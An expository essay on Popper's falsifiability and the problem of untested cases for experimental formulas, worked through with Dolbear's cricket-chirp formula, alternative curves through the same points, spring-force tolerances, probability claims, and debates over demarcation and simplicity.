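# Popper's falsifiability and the untested cases of an experimental formula

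## What an experimental formula claims and why untested cases raise a problem

An experimental formula is an equation fitted to measurements rather than derived from a deeper theory. Scientists and engineers use such formulas when they can measure two quantities together but have no theory of how one depends on the other. The number of measurements is always finite, yet people also use the formula at values nobody has measured. Whether this is justified is an old question in the philosophy of science, and one well-known response relies on falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), Karl Popper (1959) used falsifiability to separate empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. In Popper's view, a good formula should be able to fail at a new value, though many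 people see that as a defect.

### The cricket thermometer

In 1897 the American physicist Amos Dolbear published a very short note on how to tell the temperature from the chirping of crickets. According to the online magazine Priceonomics, Dolbear worked from three observations in a meadow near home: roughly 40 chirps a minute at around 50 °F, 80 at 60 °F and 120 at 70 °F. These lie on a straight line. With T for the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and N for the number of chirps per minute, the line is

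N = 4T − 160.

Rearranged, the formula is T = 40 + N/4, which people still teach as counting the chirps in fifteen seconds and adding 40.

Dolbear had chirp rates for three temperatures, but his equation gives one for 65 °F (100 a minute), for 65.1 °F, and for every one of the infinitely many temperatures between 50 and 70 °F. It also gives rates outside that range, including 200 chirps a minute at 90 °F and minus 32 at freezing point. A negative rate is impossible, but nothing in the equation shows where to stop using it. *Can crickets tell the temperature?*, a guide for amateurs from the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, also goes from a few measurements to a general formula. It recommends counting chirps at ten or more different temperatures and drawing the line that best fits the points, after which the reader can put any number of chirps into the equation.

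The tested range of a formula is the set of values and conditions at which someone has compared it with measurement. Using the formula between its tested values is interpolation, and using it beyond them is extrapolation. Given Dolbear's three observations, using his formula at 65 °F is interpolation and using it at 90 °F is extrapolation.

The word "conditions" matters in that definition because a case can fall outside a formula's tested range even when its temperature falls inside it. Dolbear never recorded the species of cricket. Later readers settled on the snowy tree cricket, for which the Orthopterists' Society gives two formulas. In the eastern United States, the temperature in °F is the number of chirps in 13 seconds plus 40. West of the Great Plains, where the same species chirps a little faster, it is the number in 12.5 seconds plus 38. A cricket chirping 120 times a minute therefore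 indicates 66 °F in the east and 63 °F in the west. NOAA's worked example, based on one chorus of local crickets, gives the temperature as 0.71 times the number of chirps in 15 seconds, plus 46.7. For 48 chirps, that is about 81 °F, while Dolbear's rule gives 88 °F.

More measurements widen the tested range. Priceonomics reports that the brothers Carl and Edward Bessey made 82 observations on eight snowy tree crickets in 1898 and found Dolbear's formula accurate to within a degree every time. That is much better evidence than three evenings in a meadow, but it is still only 82 observations, and the formula covers every warm evening when a cricket of the right kind sings.

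### Singular, universal and existential claims

Dolbear recorded singular statements in the meadow and published a universal claim. A singular statement is about one case at a definite place and time, such as "on this evening, in this meadow, at 60 °F, the crickets chirped 80 times a minute". A universal claim is a statement that something holds in every case of a kind, such as "at every temperature the rate is 4T − 160". An existential claim is a statement that at least one case of a kind exists, such as "there is a temperature at which the rate is not 4T − 160".

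The last two examples are negations of each other. Popper points out that denying a universal claim always means asserting that something exists. To deny that all ravens are black is to assert that there is a raven somewhere that isn't black. So one can also read a universal claim as a prohibition. Asserting the cricket formula without restriction rules out every combination of temperature and chirp rate that lies off the line.

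Popper also warns against a kind of statement that only looks universal. "At every temperature Dolbear recorded, the rate was 4T − 160" contains the word "every", but it summarizes a finite list that anyone with the notebook can check completely. Someone who claims only this has no problem about untested cases, but also can't use the formula to work out the temperature from a new count of chirps.

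### Other curves through the same points

The difficulty is easiest to see with bare numbers. Suppose that three measurements give the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), with no error at all. The formula y = 2x fits them perfectly. So does

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

whatever number one chooses for c. At x = 1 the first bracket is zero, at x = 2 the second is, and at x = 3 the third, so at each measured point the extra term vanishes and leaves 2x.

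At x = 4 the brackets are 3, 2 and 1, which multiply to 6, so the second formula gives 8 + 6c. This can take any value, depending on c. Setting c to 92/6, or about 15.3, makes y equal 100 at x = 4, and the curve still passes exactly through the three measured points. The formulas also differ between the measured points. At x = 2.5 the brackets are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the second formula differs from the first by −0.375c.

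| x | y = 2x | c = 1 | c = −1 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 4.625 | 5.375 | 4.996 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 8.06 |
| 10 | 20 | 524 | −484 | 25.04 |

The last column should most worry anyone who uses such a formula in practice. With c = 0.01, the gap at x = 2.5 is less than a hundredth, too small for most instruments to detect, but by x = 10 it has grown to five. The same problem arises with Dolbear's cricket formula. If we add 0.01(T − 50)(T − 60)(T − 70) to it, the new formula still matches all three observations. But it gives about 96 chirps at 65 °F, compared with 100 from Dolbear's formula, and 220 at 80 °F, compared with 160.

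Interpolation is risky, as well as extrapolation. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, uses four data points, at X = 1, 3, 4 and 9, that all fit F(X) = 2X. They also fit F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9). At X = 7, which is inside the tested range, the first formula gives 14 and the second gives −130.

A further measurement of 8 at x = 4 would rule out every curve in the table with c other than zero. But multiplying the extra term by (x − 4) produces a new family that fits all four points and gives 10 + 24c at x = 5. In *Theory of Probability*, the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys (1948) generalised this using the law for a falling body, s = a + ut + ½gt², where s is the distance below a fixed level at time t. However many instants t₁, t₂, … tₙ an observer has recorded, one can add a term f(t)(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ), where f is any function that stays finite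 at those instants. The resulting law agrees with every past observation and can give any distance at some other instant, inside the observed period or outside it. Jeffreys adds that of the infinitely many laws that have fitted so far, infinitely many "will inevitably be wrong in the next instance".

Measurement errors make the problem slightly worse, because they usually cause the simple law to miss the readings by a little. A polynomial with n terms can always fit n readings exactly, yet physicists still assert the simple law. Jeffreys points out that people may therefore prefer a formula that isn't the best fit.

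In these examples c is an adjustable parameter, a number set by fitting a formula to data, but the three points do not determine its value. A trained AI model is also a formula, with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and people know its behaviour only from finitely many trials. Any claim about what it does on all inputs of some kind therefore goes beyond the evidence, just as y = 2x does at x = 4.

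### Hume's argument

David Hume argued in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, that no reasoning leads from the tested values to the untested ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets the argument out as a dilemma. Bread that looks a certain way has always nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. This expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the uniformity principle. The dilemma concerns how anyone could argue for that assumption.

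Pure reasoning cannot establish that a formula holds in untested cases. Hume held that it can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and one can suppose without contradiction that nature will change course or that the next loaf will be poisonous. The curves in the table illustrate this with numbers. A formula exists that gives y = 2, 4 and 6 at x = 1, 2 and 3, and y = 14 at x = 4, so these four values are consistent, and no deduction from the three measurements can rule out the value at x = 4.

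The defender's other option is to appeal to experience and argue that simple formulas that fitted well have usually gone on fitting at new values, so this one probably will too. But that track record consists of tested cases. Applying it to a formula and a value outside those cases assumes that the new case will resemble the old ones, which is what the defender has to show.

Hume wrote about past and future, but the argument depends very little on time. It also applies if the measurement at x = 2.5 is one that anybody could have made last year but nobody did.

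Popper restates the circle as a regress. A "principle of induction" that licensed the step from tested cases to a universal claim would itself be a universal claim. If people believed it because of experience, they would need a second principle to license that step, a third for the second, and so on without end. Popper also thought it was no use retreating from "the formula holds" to "the formula probably holds", because the probability would need justifying too and the regress would start again. This last point is more contested than the rest. Henderson describes several attempts to show by pure reasoning that the conclusion of an inductive inference is at least likely. Hume's remark about contradiction does not by itself rule this out.

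Hume attributed the expectation that bread will nourish us to custom, a habit of mind that serves people well, and he never told anyone to give it up. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant that such expectations are unjustified or only that reasoning doesn't produce them. The step from tested to untested cases is not deductively valid, but that is not a flaw in itself. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, a valid deduction is safe because its conclusion contains nothing that the premises did not already contain. A prediction for x = 4 must add something new to be useful.

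### Three objections that people run together

In conversation, people tend to run together three objections about untested values. They may say that a formula has been checked at only three points and that the result at x = 4 could be anything, so the formula is wrong, or at least unproven, or at least no better than the others. A reply to one of these objections can leave the other two unanswered.

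The refutation objection is that a formula is refuted if it might fail at an untested value. It concerns a formula's status today, before anyone has measured at x = 4, and it applies equally to every column of the table. Answering it requires saying what refutes a formula, and in particular whether a possible failure counts as much as an observed one. Popper's distinction between falsifiable and falsified claims bears directly on this question.

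The proof objection is that no finite set of tests can establish the formula. Someone who raises it may accept that y = 2x is true everywhere but deny that testing can ever show this, since, as Popper says of natural laws, one would have to check every event to which the law might apply. Hume's argument is enough to support the objection, so the cubic curves are hardly needed. Answering it requires deciding whether science needs proof of this kind and, if it doesn't, what the tests are for.

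The preference objection is that the tests give no reason to prefer the formula to rivals that fit equally well. It holds even if nobody expects proof. Suppose an engineer has to set a machine tomorrow for x = 4. She must set the dial to 8, 14 or 2, and the three measurements are consistent with all of these settings. A rival formula can even agree with y = 2x everywhere except at x = 4. She needs a reason to choose one setting over the others, and that reason must bear on the untested value.

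An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, reports that Popper stated the problem of induction in two ways. The first asks whether evidence can establish that a theory is true, and the second, weaker version asks whether we can justify preferring one theory as better supported than another. Popper declared both problems insoluble. Yet he also wanted scientists to prefer theories that had survived serious attempts to refute them, and it is not obvious how anyone can hold both views when an engineer needs a number from the formula for an untested case.

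## Stating a formula so that an observation could refute it

Suppose someone measures at x = 4 for the first time and reads 14. The formula y = 2x gives 8 there, so either the formula is false or the measurement went wrong. According to the refutation objection, the formula was refuted before anyone took the reading, because a reading of 14 was possible. Popper's reply depends on one rule of inference and on which statements can serve as its premises.

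### How one reading can refute a formula

The rule is an old one from classical logic, modus tollens. Popper states it in section 18 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*: if a conclusion p follows from a set of statements t, and p is false, then t is false too. For the reading at x = 4, it works like this:

1. If y = 2x holds everywhere, and x is 4 here, then y is 8 here.
2. But y is not 8 here.
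3. So "y = 2x holds everywhere" and "x is 4 here" are not both true.

If x really was 4, the formula is false. This inference is deductive, so it doesn't assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume's argument doesn't apply to it. But it shows only that at least one of the premises is false, and in a laboratory the premises also include assumptions about the instruments.

A reading of 8 at x = 4 would not prove the formula, because infinitely many other curves would still fit the data. Popper bases his proposal in section 6 on an asymmetry. Reports of single cases can contradict a universal claim, but they can never imply one. He qualifies this in section 15, where he says the logic itself is symmetrical, because a single case can prove an existential claim but can never refute one. The asymmetry appears because scientists test claims against reports of single cases.

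### Potential falsifiers

Popper calls a report that can serve in such a test a basic statement. Under the rules in section 28, it must have the form "there is a so-and-so at this place and time" and describe something observable, which other suitably placed people could check. He declines to define "observable", but offers the position and movement of ordinary-sized bodies as a substitute. "The pointer on this dial is at rest at 14" would qualify.

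A claim is falsifiable if it has at least one potential falsifier, which is a basic statement that contradicts it. For y = 2x, one potential falsifier is "x was 4 here and y was 14". It gives a starting condition and a result that differs from the prediction, and both are necessary because the formula alone implies no observation. Popper's example is that "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" don't contradict each other, since both are true if there are no swans. Similarly, y = 2x and y = 3x are compatible if x is always zero.

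A universal claim by itself implies conditionals, such as "if there is a swan in this place, it is white". Popper does not count these as tests, because almost every place has no swan in it and would therefore count as a success for any theory about swans. If they did count, a formula for the force in a stretched spring would pass a test at every moment the spring was unstretched.

A report can be a potential falsifier even if nobody has made or believed it. Popper's class of basic statements contains every conceivable report of the right form, including many that contradict one another. The formula y = 2x has infinitely many potential falsifiers at x = 4 alone, one for each value of y other than 8.

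### Falsifiable and falsified

One can determine whether a claim is falsifiable without making observations, because the answer depends on the claim's logical relation to possible reports. Showing that the claim has been falsified does require observations. In section 22, Popper requires that scientists accept a basic statement that contradicts the theory and that the contrary result be reproducible, so a few stray readings are not enough.

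Popper doesn't insist on actual repetition every time. Someone who reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo has made a claim that others can test, even if the birds have since died, because there are still witnesses and documents. Acceptance of a report is never final, so a verdict of "falsified" can turn out to be mistaken. In section 29 he points out that anyone can test a basic statement further by deducing other statements from it, and that investigators decide to stop at statements on which they can easily agree.

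A claim can be both falsifiable and falsified, so calling it falsifiable does not imply that it is true. Lummer and Pringsheim tested two formulas for the radiation from hot bodies, one from Rayleigh and Jeans and the other from Wien, and both failed. Popper used them as examples of theories that are false but still belong to empirical science, in a later introduction that *Notes on Popper's Realism and The Aim Of Science* quotes at length.

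The formula y = 2x is falsifiable because an observation could conflict with it, but only an actual conflicting observation refutes it. Treating the possibility as a refutation leads to a contradiction. The reading at x = 4 might or might not be 8. If a possible contrary reading were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both "y is 8 at x = 4" and "y is not 8 at x = 4", although one of them must be true.

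The objection would also favour the wrong statements. It would rule out every forecast anyone could use, but not Popper's example in section 6, "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no weather can contradict.

### "It fails somewhere"

A critic may claim only that the formula fails at some untested value, without claiming that the reading at x = 4 will be 14. This sounds more modest than the formula and may well be true, but it is an existential claim, and section 15 explains why no test can count against it. If the formula holds at x = 4, the critic can point to x = 5, and if it holds there too, to x = 4.5. There are always more values to test, so the critic's claim has no potential falsifiers.

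Popper classes an isolated claim such as "the formula fails somewhere" as metaphysical, by which he does not mean that it is false or meaningless. One contrary reading would prove the critic right. Until someone finds one, though, the critic has not described a result that would count against the formula more than against its rivals, because the claim fits a failure at x = 4 as well as one at x = 4,000,000.

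The history of element 72, hafnium, shows how a claim that something exists can become testable. The periodic table implied that the element existed, but according to Popper, every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from a theory of the atom, and chemists then knew what to look for.

A critic of the formula can also make an objection refutable by naming a value of x and a minimum error. "It fails at x = 4" names a value but is still hard to refute, since a reading of 8.00 from an instrument accurate to 0.01 leaves room for a true value of 8.003. The same reading would refute "At x = 4, y differs from 8 by at least 0.5." A critic who says that y is 14 at x = 4 has a prediction that can compete with the formula's.

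A critic can also make a refutable claim by naming a limited set of values instead of a single one. Popper adds in a later note to section 66 that a "there is" claim is untestable only when the search has no bound. If the critic says that the formula is wrong by at least 0.5 at one of the whole numbers from 4 to 20, seventeen sufficiently accurate readings, one at each number, could refute the claim.

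### Sharpening a claim about a spring

The defender must also be specific. According to textbooks, for example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to its extension. This statement doesn't give the constant, so a single reading can't conflict with it, because some constant fits any force and extension. Two readings could conflict with it, but only if someone had decided how closely the forces must follow the proportion. And because a spring deforms when pulled hard enough, a defender can dismiss any bad reading by saying that the spring was overstretched.

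A sharper version would be that F = 50 N/m × x, within 1%, for this spring at extensions from 0 to 10 cm and temperatures from 15 to 25 °C. Here F is the force in newtons and x is the extension in metres. At 5 cm the formula gives 50 × 0.05 = 2.50 N, and the tolerance allows 2.475 to 2.525 N. If the experimenter stretches the spring to 5 cm at 20 °C and gets 2.60 N, which is 4% too high, and a repeat measurement gives the same value, the result conflicts with the claim.

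The claim stops at 10 cm and 25 °C, so a reading at 12 cm neither refutes nor supports it, even if the force there is double what the formula gives. The same is true of a reading at 5 cm when the laboratory is at 30 °C. Such readings may still matter a great deal to someone who wants to use the spring in those conditions.

The instrument also has to be accurate enough. With a force gauge accurate only to 0.2 N, a reading of 2.60 N is compatible with a true force of 2.50 N. Even a gauge accurate to 0.01 N leaves borderline cases. If it reads 2.53 N, the true force may be on either side of the limit. Popper says in section 37 that the ends of a measurement interval are themselves small intervals, and that stating them is useless unless one can fix them much more precisely than the original quantity. The remedy is to use a better gauge or to decide in advance how to treat readings near the limit.

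Popper's example is the charge of the electron. Physicists of the time, following Robert Millikan, gave it as (4.774 ± 0.005) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The modern value is about 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because the physicists had stated such a narrow interval, later measurements could show that it was wrong.

The 1% tolerance is too strict near zero. At an extension of 1 mm, the formula gives 0.05 N, so the claim allows an error of only 0.0005 N, and a little friction in the apparatus could cause a larger one. A careful experimenter would write "within 1% or 0.01 N, whichever is larger", or start the range at 1 cm. Asking which readings would count as failures makes problems like this easier to notice.

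Some ways of limiting the range leave the claim with no content. If someone says that force is proportional to extension up to the limit of proportionality, and defines that limit as the point where force stops being proportional to extension, no reading can conflict with the statement. In the later introduction, Popper describes a person who is shown a black swan and replies that it can't be a swan, because swans are essentially white. To prevent this, he proposes asking anyone who puts forward an empirical theory to say beforehand under what conditions they would regard it as falsified. Stating the range as "up to 10 cm" rather than "up to wherever it stops working" meets this demand.

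The sharpened claim also names an individual spring, so Popper would not call it strictly universal. This doesn't make it less testable. It still covers every extension from 0 to 10 cm on every occasion, so no list of readings can include every case.

### Safer claims tell us less

The experimenter could have made the claim safer by choosing a narrower range or a wider tolerance, because fewer possible readings would then refute it. The table compares three possible readings with four versions of the spring claim, all for 15–25 °C and with the same constant. The formula gives 2.50 N at 5 cm, 4.00 N at 8 cm and 6.00 N at 12 cm.

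| Version | 2.60 N at 5 cm | 4.12 N at 8 cm | 6.60 N at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 cm, within 1% | conflicts | conflicts | no bearing |
| 0–6 cm, within 1% | conflicts | no bearing | no bearing |
| 0–10 cm, within 5% | allowed | allowed | no bearing |
| 0–15 cm, within 1% | conflicts | conflicts | conflicts |

In sections 33 to 36, Popper counts one claim as more falsifiable than another if it has all of the other's potential falsifiers and some more besides. In his example, "all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" is more falsifiable than "all orbits of planets are circles", which covers fewer bodies, and than "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses", which allows more shapes.

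The comparison doesn't rank two claims if each rules out a reading that the other allows. For example, a reading of 2.60 N at 5 cm would refute the 0–6 cm claim with a 1% tolerance, but not the 0–10 cm claim with a 5% tolerance. A reading of 4.40 N at 8 cm would refute only the second claim.

When the comparison does apply, the safer claim follows from the riskier one. If the force is within 1% of the formula from 0 to 10 cm, it is also within 5%, so the safer claim is at least as probable. Popper accepts this. In section 34 he says that what he calls a theory's logical probability falls as its falsifiability rises. He recommends the more falsifiable theory because it tells us more about the world and gives scientists more ways to find a mistake.

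That is good advice for someone looking for laws, but less so for an engineer, who has to live with the consequences of a mistake. If she is designing a kitchen scale that must be accurate to within 5% and never stretches the spring beyond 6 cm, she has no reason to claim that the formula is accurate to within 1% at 15 cm. But her claim must cover every extension the scale will use, including those she hasn't tested.

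### Claims about probability

Many experimental formulas don't rule out any reading. Suppose the experimenter claims that the force is 50 N/m × x plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 N. A reading of 2.60 N at 5 cm is then ten standard deviations from the expected 2.50 N. The chance of an error at least that large is roughly 1 in 10²³, but it is not zero, so the reading doesn't contradict the claim.

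Taking more readings doesn't remove the difficulty. If a coin is fair, the chance of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which gets very small as n grows but never reaches zero. Popper argues in section 65 that no finite series of tosses can contradict a statement about probability. Even long and frequent runs of odd results could belong to one odd stretch in a much longer series that is normal overall. Physicists nevertheless routinely test probability claims and reject some of them. Popper concedes that this must look like "a fatal blow to my basic ideas on method".

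Popper's rule for using such claims, given in section 68, is never to explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. Without a rule, he points out in section 67, people could explain anything by chance. They could say that particles move entirely at random and that we happen to live in a period when they look as if they obey the law of gravity, since such a period is almost certain to occur in a world that lasts long enough. A single reading of 2.60 N may be an accident. But if the experimenter can produce 2.60 N whenever she stretches the spring to 5 cm, she should treat the claim about random errors as falsified, even though the readings do not logically contradict it.

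The rule seems to need a threshold below which a probability can be neglected. Popper imagines asking a physicist whether to neglect chances of 0.001 or 0.000001, and the physicist answers that the choice hardly matters with enough events. Suppose we reject the claim that the coin is fair if a fair coin would have only a 0.001 chance of producing a share of heads that far from 50%. With 100 tosses, the limits are roughly 34% and 66%. Using 0.000001 instead moves them to about 26% and 74%. With a million tosses, the same change only moves them from about 49.84% and 50.16% to about 49.76% and 50.24%.

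This works well for the pressure of a gas, which depends on an enormous number of molecular collisions, but less well for twenty readings from a spring, where the choice of threshold can decide whether the formula is rejected. Popper later admitted in a note that cases other than these extreme mass effects require "very subtle statistical methods". So a probability claim is falsifiable only together with a rule for rejecting it, and the experimenter should state the rule before taking the readings.

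### Does falsifiability separate science from pseudoscience?

Popper proposed falsifiability as the criterion separating empirical science from everything else. Norton (2025) argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that this criterion is far too easy to satisfy. Nineteenth-century flat-earth theories put the North Pole at the centre of a disc, which implies that the southern tips of Africa and South America are much farther apart than on a globe, and sailors could check that distance. Dowsers predict that they can find underground water with a stick, and in 1986 the German government paid for a trial with 500 of them. Both theories are falsifiable, but Norton thinks that neither deserves any scientific credit.

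Calling a theory unfalsifiable can also backfire. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested". Creationists answered that their theory would be refuted by a step-by-step evolutionary path to the rotating motor that some bacteria use to swim. In 2008 the Academy described such a path. Norton finds the description effective but points out that the Academy was now falsifying a theory it had called untestable.

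Norton also thinks that the criterion excludes too much. One of his examples is the suggestion that there might be an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen in the periodic table. No search could refute it, so it isn't falsifiable, but it was sensible to wonder about until atomic physics ruled it out. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, he adds the case of archaeologists who record everything at a site before builders level it. Their theory about the people who lived there can make no new predictions about the site because all the evidence has been collected. He also takes up the philosopher Carl Hempel's logical complaint that "all electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable but its negation, "some electron does not", isn't. By the criterion, a scientist who wonders whether the first statement is false is no longer doing science.

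A follower of Popper can answer much of this. Popper says in section 20 that one can't sort theories by logical form alone, because people who are determined to protect a theory from refutation can always do so. One must also look at how its supporters treat it. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, therefore adds rules of method as a "methodological supplement" to the definition. The highest rule is that no other rule of procedure may protect a scientific statement against falsification. On this view, falsifiability is a minimum logical requirement. The flat earth theory meets it, but its supporters break the rules by explaining away every bad result. Popper writes that even classical mechanics can have dogmatic defenders.

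The reply to Hempel's complaint is that Popper never said scientists may not think about unfalsifiable statements. In a note to section 15, he also allows an existential claim to add to a theory's testable content when it comes with other statements, as it did with hafnium. The archaeologists' theory is harder to accommodate. Popper's logical criterion requires only a possible report that would contradict the theory, so a report of contrary remains at the site would arguably be enough, even though nobody can now go and look. On that reading, however, the criterion no longer shows whether anyone can carry out a test, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether a theory is testable.

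I think Norton is right about demarcation, at least if the question is whether one simple property of a theory can separate science from non-science. The rules Popper added are mostly what excludes the flat earth, and he himself calls them conventions. In Error Statistics' *Revisiting Popper's Demarcation of Science 2017* (2017), the philosopher Deborah Mayo makes the related suggestion that the demand should apply to inquiries instead of theories. We would then ask whether the people testing dowsing are really trying to find something out.

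Norton still treats a lack of falsifiability as a warning sign. If no observation could count against a proposal, it may have no connection with evidence, or its supporters may be evading a refutation. Someone judging a formula needs only this warning at this stage. It shows that "roughly proportional" and "up to the limit of proportionality" are unfinished claims. It doesn't help with the choice between y = 2x and y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because both are falsifiable and the three measurements refute neither.

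## Choosing among simple and complex formulas that fit the same data

Most people who saw the readings (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) would choose y = 2x over y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), and would probably explain that it is simpler. In section 42 of his book, Popper agrees that an unlimited number of curves pass through any finite set of points, and asks what this explanation is worth. Earlier philosophers had recommended the simplest curve without explaining why a straight line counts as simpler than a parabola, or why a simple law has any advantage beyond elegance and convenience. One of them, Moritz Schlick, thought that simplicity was partly a matter of taste, but he also observed that a scientist who fits a very simple formula to a series of observations is "immediately convinced that he has discovered a law".

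One proposal at the time was to measure a curve's simplicity by its average curvature. Popper objected that the far ends of a hyperbola are almost straight, so they would count as much simpler than a circle. Nobody had also explained why anyone should prefer flat curves, and the engineer who has to set her machine for x = 4 needs a reason too.

### Twenty points on a line

The mathematician Hermann Weyl considered an argument from improbability, which Popper quotes at length. Suppose twenty pairs of values lie on a straight line, within the accuracy of the measurements. If the true law were not linear, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for twenty arbitrarily chosen readings to fall on a line. So the law is presumably linear, and one can use the line to predict values between the readings and beyond them.

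Weyl rejected this argument. Many other functions pass through the same twenty points but depart widely from the line elsewhere, and it would be just as extraordinary for the readings to fall on any one of those curves if it were not the true law. For example, if each reading could take any of 100 distinguishable values with equal chance, the probability that all twenty fall on a given curve is 1 in 100²⁰, whether that curve is the straight line or one that swings wildly between the points.

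Weyl concluded that mathematics must supply a class of functions beforehand, chosen for its mathematical simplicity, and that the class must have fewer adjustable parameters than there are observations. The second condition makes sense, since a polynomial with twenty coefficients could fit any twenty readings. But Weyl did not say what mathematical simplicity is, and Popper complained that he also never said what a simpler law offers someone who wants knowledge.

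### Simpler means easier to refute

Popper answers this in section 43 by equating simplicity with falsifiability. Comparing theories by their sets of potential falsifiers can't rank circles against parabolas, because neither set includes the other. In sections 38 and 39 he therefore counts how many observations it takes to contradict a theory. Each observation is a point on graph paper, such as the position of a planet at a certain time. A theory has dimension d if no set of d points can contradict it but some set of d + 1 points can.

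Suppose an astronomer claims that a planet moves in a circle, without saying which circle. Three positions fix a circle, and a fourth may lie off it, so Popper gives the claim dimension three. An ellipse has five adjustable parameters: two for its centre, two for the lengths of its axes and one for its tilt. The claim that the planet moves in an ellipse therefore has dimension five, and refuting it takes six positions. In general, Popper takes the dimension of a family of curves to be the number of its adjustable parameters.

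For formulas that give y as a polynomial in x, the count looks like this:

| Family | Adjustable parameters | Readings needed to refute it | Readings, out of 20, that could have refuted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a + bx | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| y = a + bx + cx² | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| polynomials of degree 19 | 20 | 21 | 0 |

This is the basis of Popper's reply to Weyl. He accepts that twenty successes are equally improbable for every curve through the points, but says the argument fails if we consider potential falsifiers instead of successes. The claim that some straight line fits all twenty readings could have failed at eighteen of them, while the claim that some polynomial of degree 19 fits could not have failed at any.

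The same counting explains why c can take any value in the family y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). A cubic has four parameters, and each reading it must fit reduces the number of free parameters by one, so three readings leave one free. A straight line has only two parameters, so two readings determine it and the third is a test, which the line y = 2x passed.

Popper therefore values simple statements, like highly falsifiable ones, because they tell us more. He finds the same link between simplicity and easy refutation in geometry. If physicists treat light rays as straight lines, any triangle of light rays whose angles clearly don't add up to 180° refutes Euclid. A rival geometry with a fixed curvature, in which the angles add up to less than 180°, is compatible with any sum below 180° until someone also measures the triangle's size. He also thinks Kepler found the planets' elliptical orbits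 partly because he began with circles. The circle hypothesis was easy enough to refute that Kepler got a clear negative result, and some useful approximations, from very shaky data.

But dimension is a property of families, and the engineer has to choose a curve. Compare the family y = mx with the family

y = m[x + ½(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)].

Each family has one adjustable parameter, m. The first reading sets m to 2 in both families, and both pass the tests at x = 2 and x = 3. At x = 4, the first family gives 8 and the second gives 14. The second family looks contrived, but counting its parameters does not reveal this. Looking at single curves does not help either, since one contrary reading can refute either y = 2x or its rival.

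Popper distinguishes two ways of lowering a family's dimension. One can restrict the shape, as in moving from ellipses to circles, or require the curve to pass through a particular point. The second way builds an individual observation into the family. The contrived family uses the places where the readings were taken, which could count as building in observations, but its equation contains only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which could also appear in a genuine physical law. Popper draws his distinction by asking whether a definition stays the same when one moves or rotates the axes, and he says this test is inappropriate for a graph of, say, pressure against temperature.

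Popper's reason for preferring simple theories also falls short of what the engineer needs. Popper quotes with approval the philosopher William Kneale, who explained that always assuming the simplest hypothesis lets us get rid of false ones most quickly. This is sound advice for someone who can keep testing, but the engineer has to set the dial before anyone takes the next reading, and the advice gives no reason to expect the simplest surviving hypothesis to be right about that reading.

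### Are simpler laws more probable?

The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys did offer such a reason before Popper's book appeared. MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Logic and Scientific Inference* lists three joint papers on probability and scientific inference, published between 1919 and 1923. In the preface to *Scientific Inference*, Jeffreys (1931) wrote that his interest came from geophysics and the study of how the solar system formed, where he constantly had to apply physical laws far outside the range of times and distances over which anyone had checked them.

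Like Popper, Wrinch and Jeffreys measured simplicity by how few adjustable parameters a law has. They also used a finer score for differential equations, described in *The stages of scientific evolution according to Dorothy Wrinch*. They added up several positive integers associated with the equation, and a smaller total meant a simpler equation. They held that scientists choose simple laws because such laws are more probable. If a simple law starts out more probable than its complicated rivals, and all of them fit the readings equally well, it remains more probable, so the engineer can set the dial to 8.

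To make this work, they had to spread a total probability of 1 over an infinite list of possible laws. They could order the laws by complexity and give the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Every law then starts with a probability above zero, which matters because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

Popper held the opposite view, that simpler laws are less probable. The riskier claim implies the safer one, as with the narrow and wide tolerances for the spring. Every straight line is also a quadratic with a zero coefficient for x², so "the law is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the law is a quadratic, possibly with a zero coefficient for x²". Popper also objected to Jeffreys giving the same initial probability to all laws with the same number of parameters. There are infinitely many laws with one parameter, such as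 y = ax, y = ax², y = ax³ and so on, and if they all had the same probability above zero, the total would be more than 1.

The second is a good objection to counting parameters alone, but the finer score can avoid it as long as the integers determine the equation, because only finitely many sets of positive integers have a given total. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because scientists usually want to compare straight lines with quadratics that really are curved. It is consistent to give the straight lines a probability of 1/2 and the curved quadratics 1/4. The full set of quadratics, which includes the straight lines, then has a probability of 3/4, which is more than 1/2, as logic requires.

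Popper anticipated this move and argued that even ellipses that are not circles are more probable than circles, since there are more of them. He divided the graph paper into small squares to make the number of possible curves finite, then counted them. Suppose b and c in y = bx + cx² can each take 100 values, and c can be zero. Then there are 100 straight lines and 9,900 parabolas. If all 10,000 are equally probable, the chance that the law is a straight line is 1 in 100.

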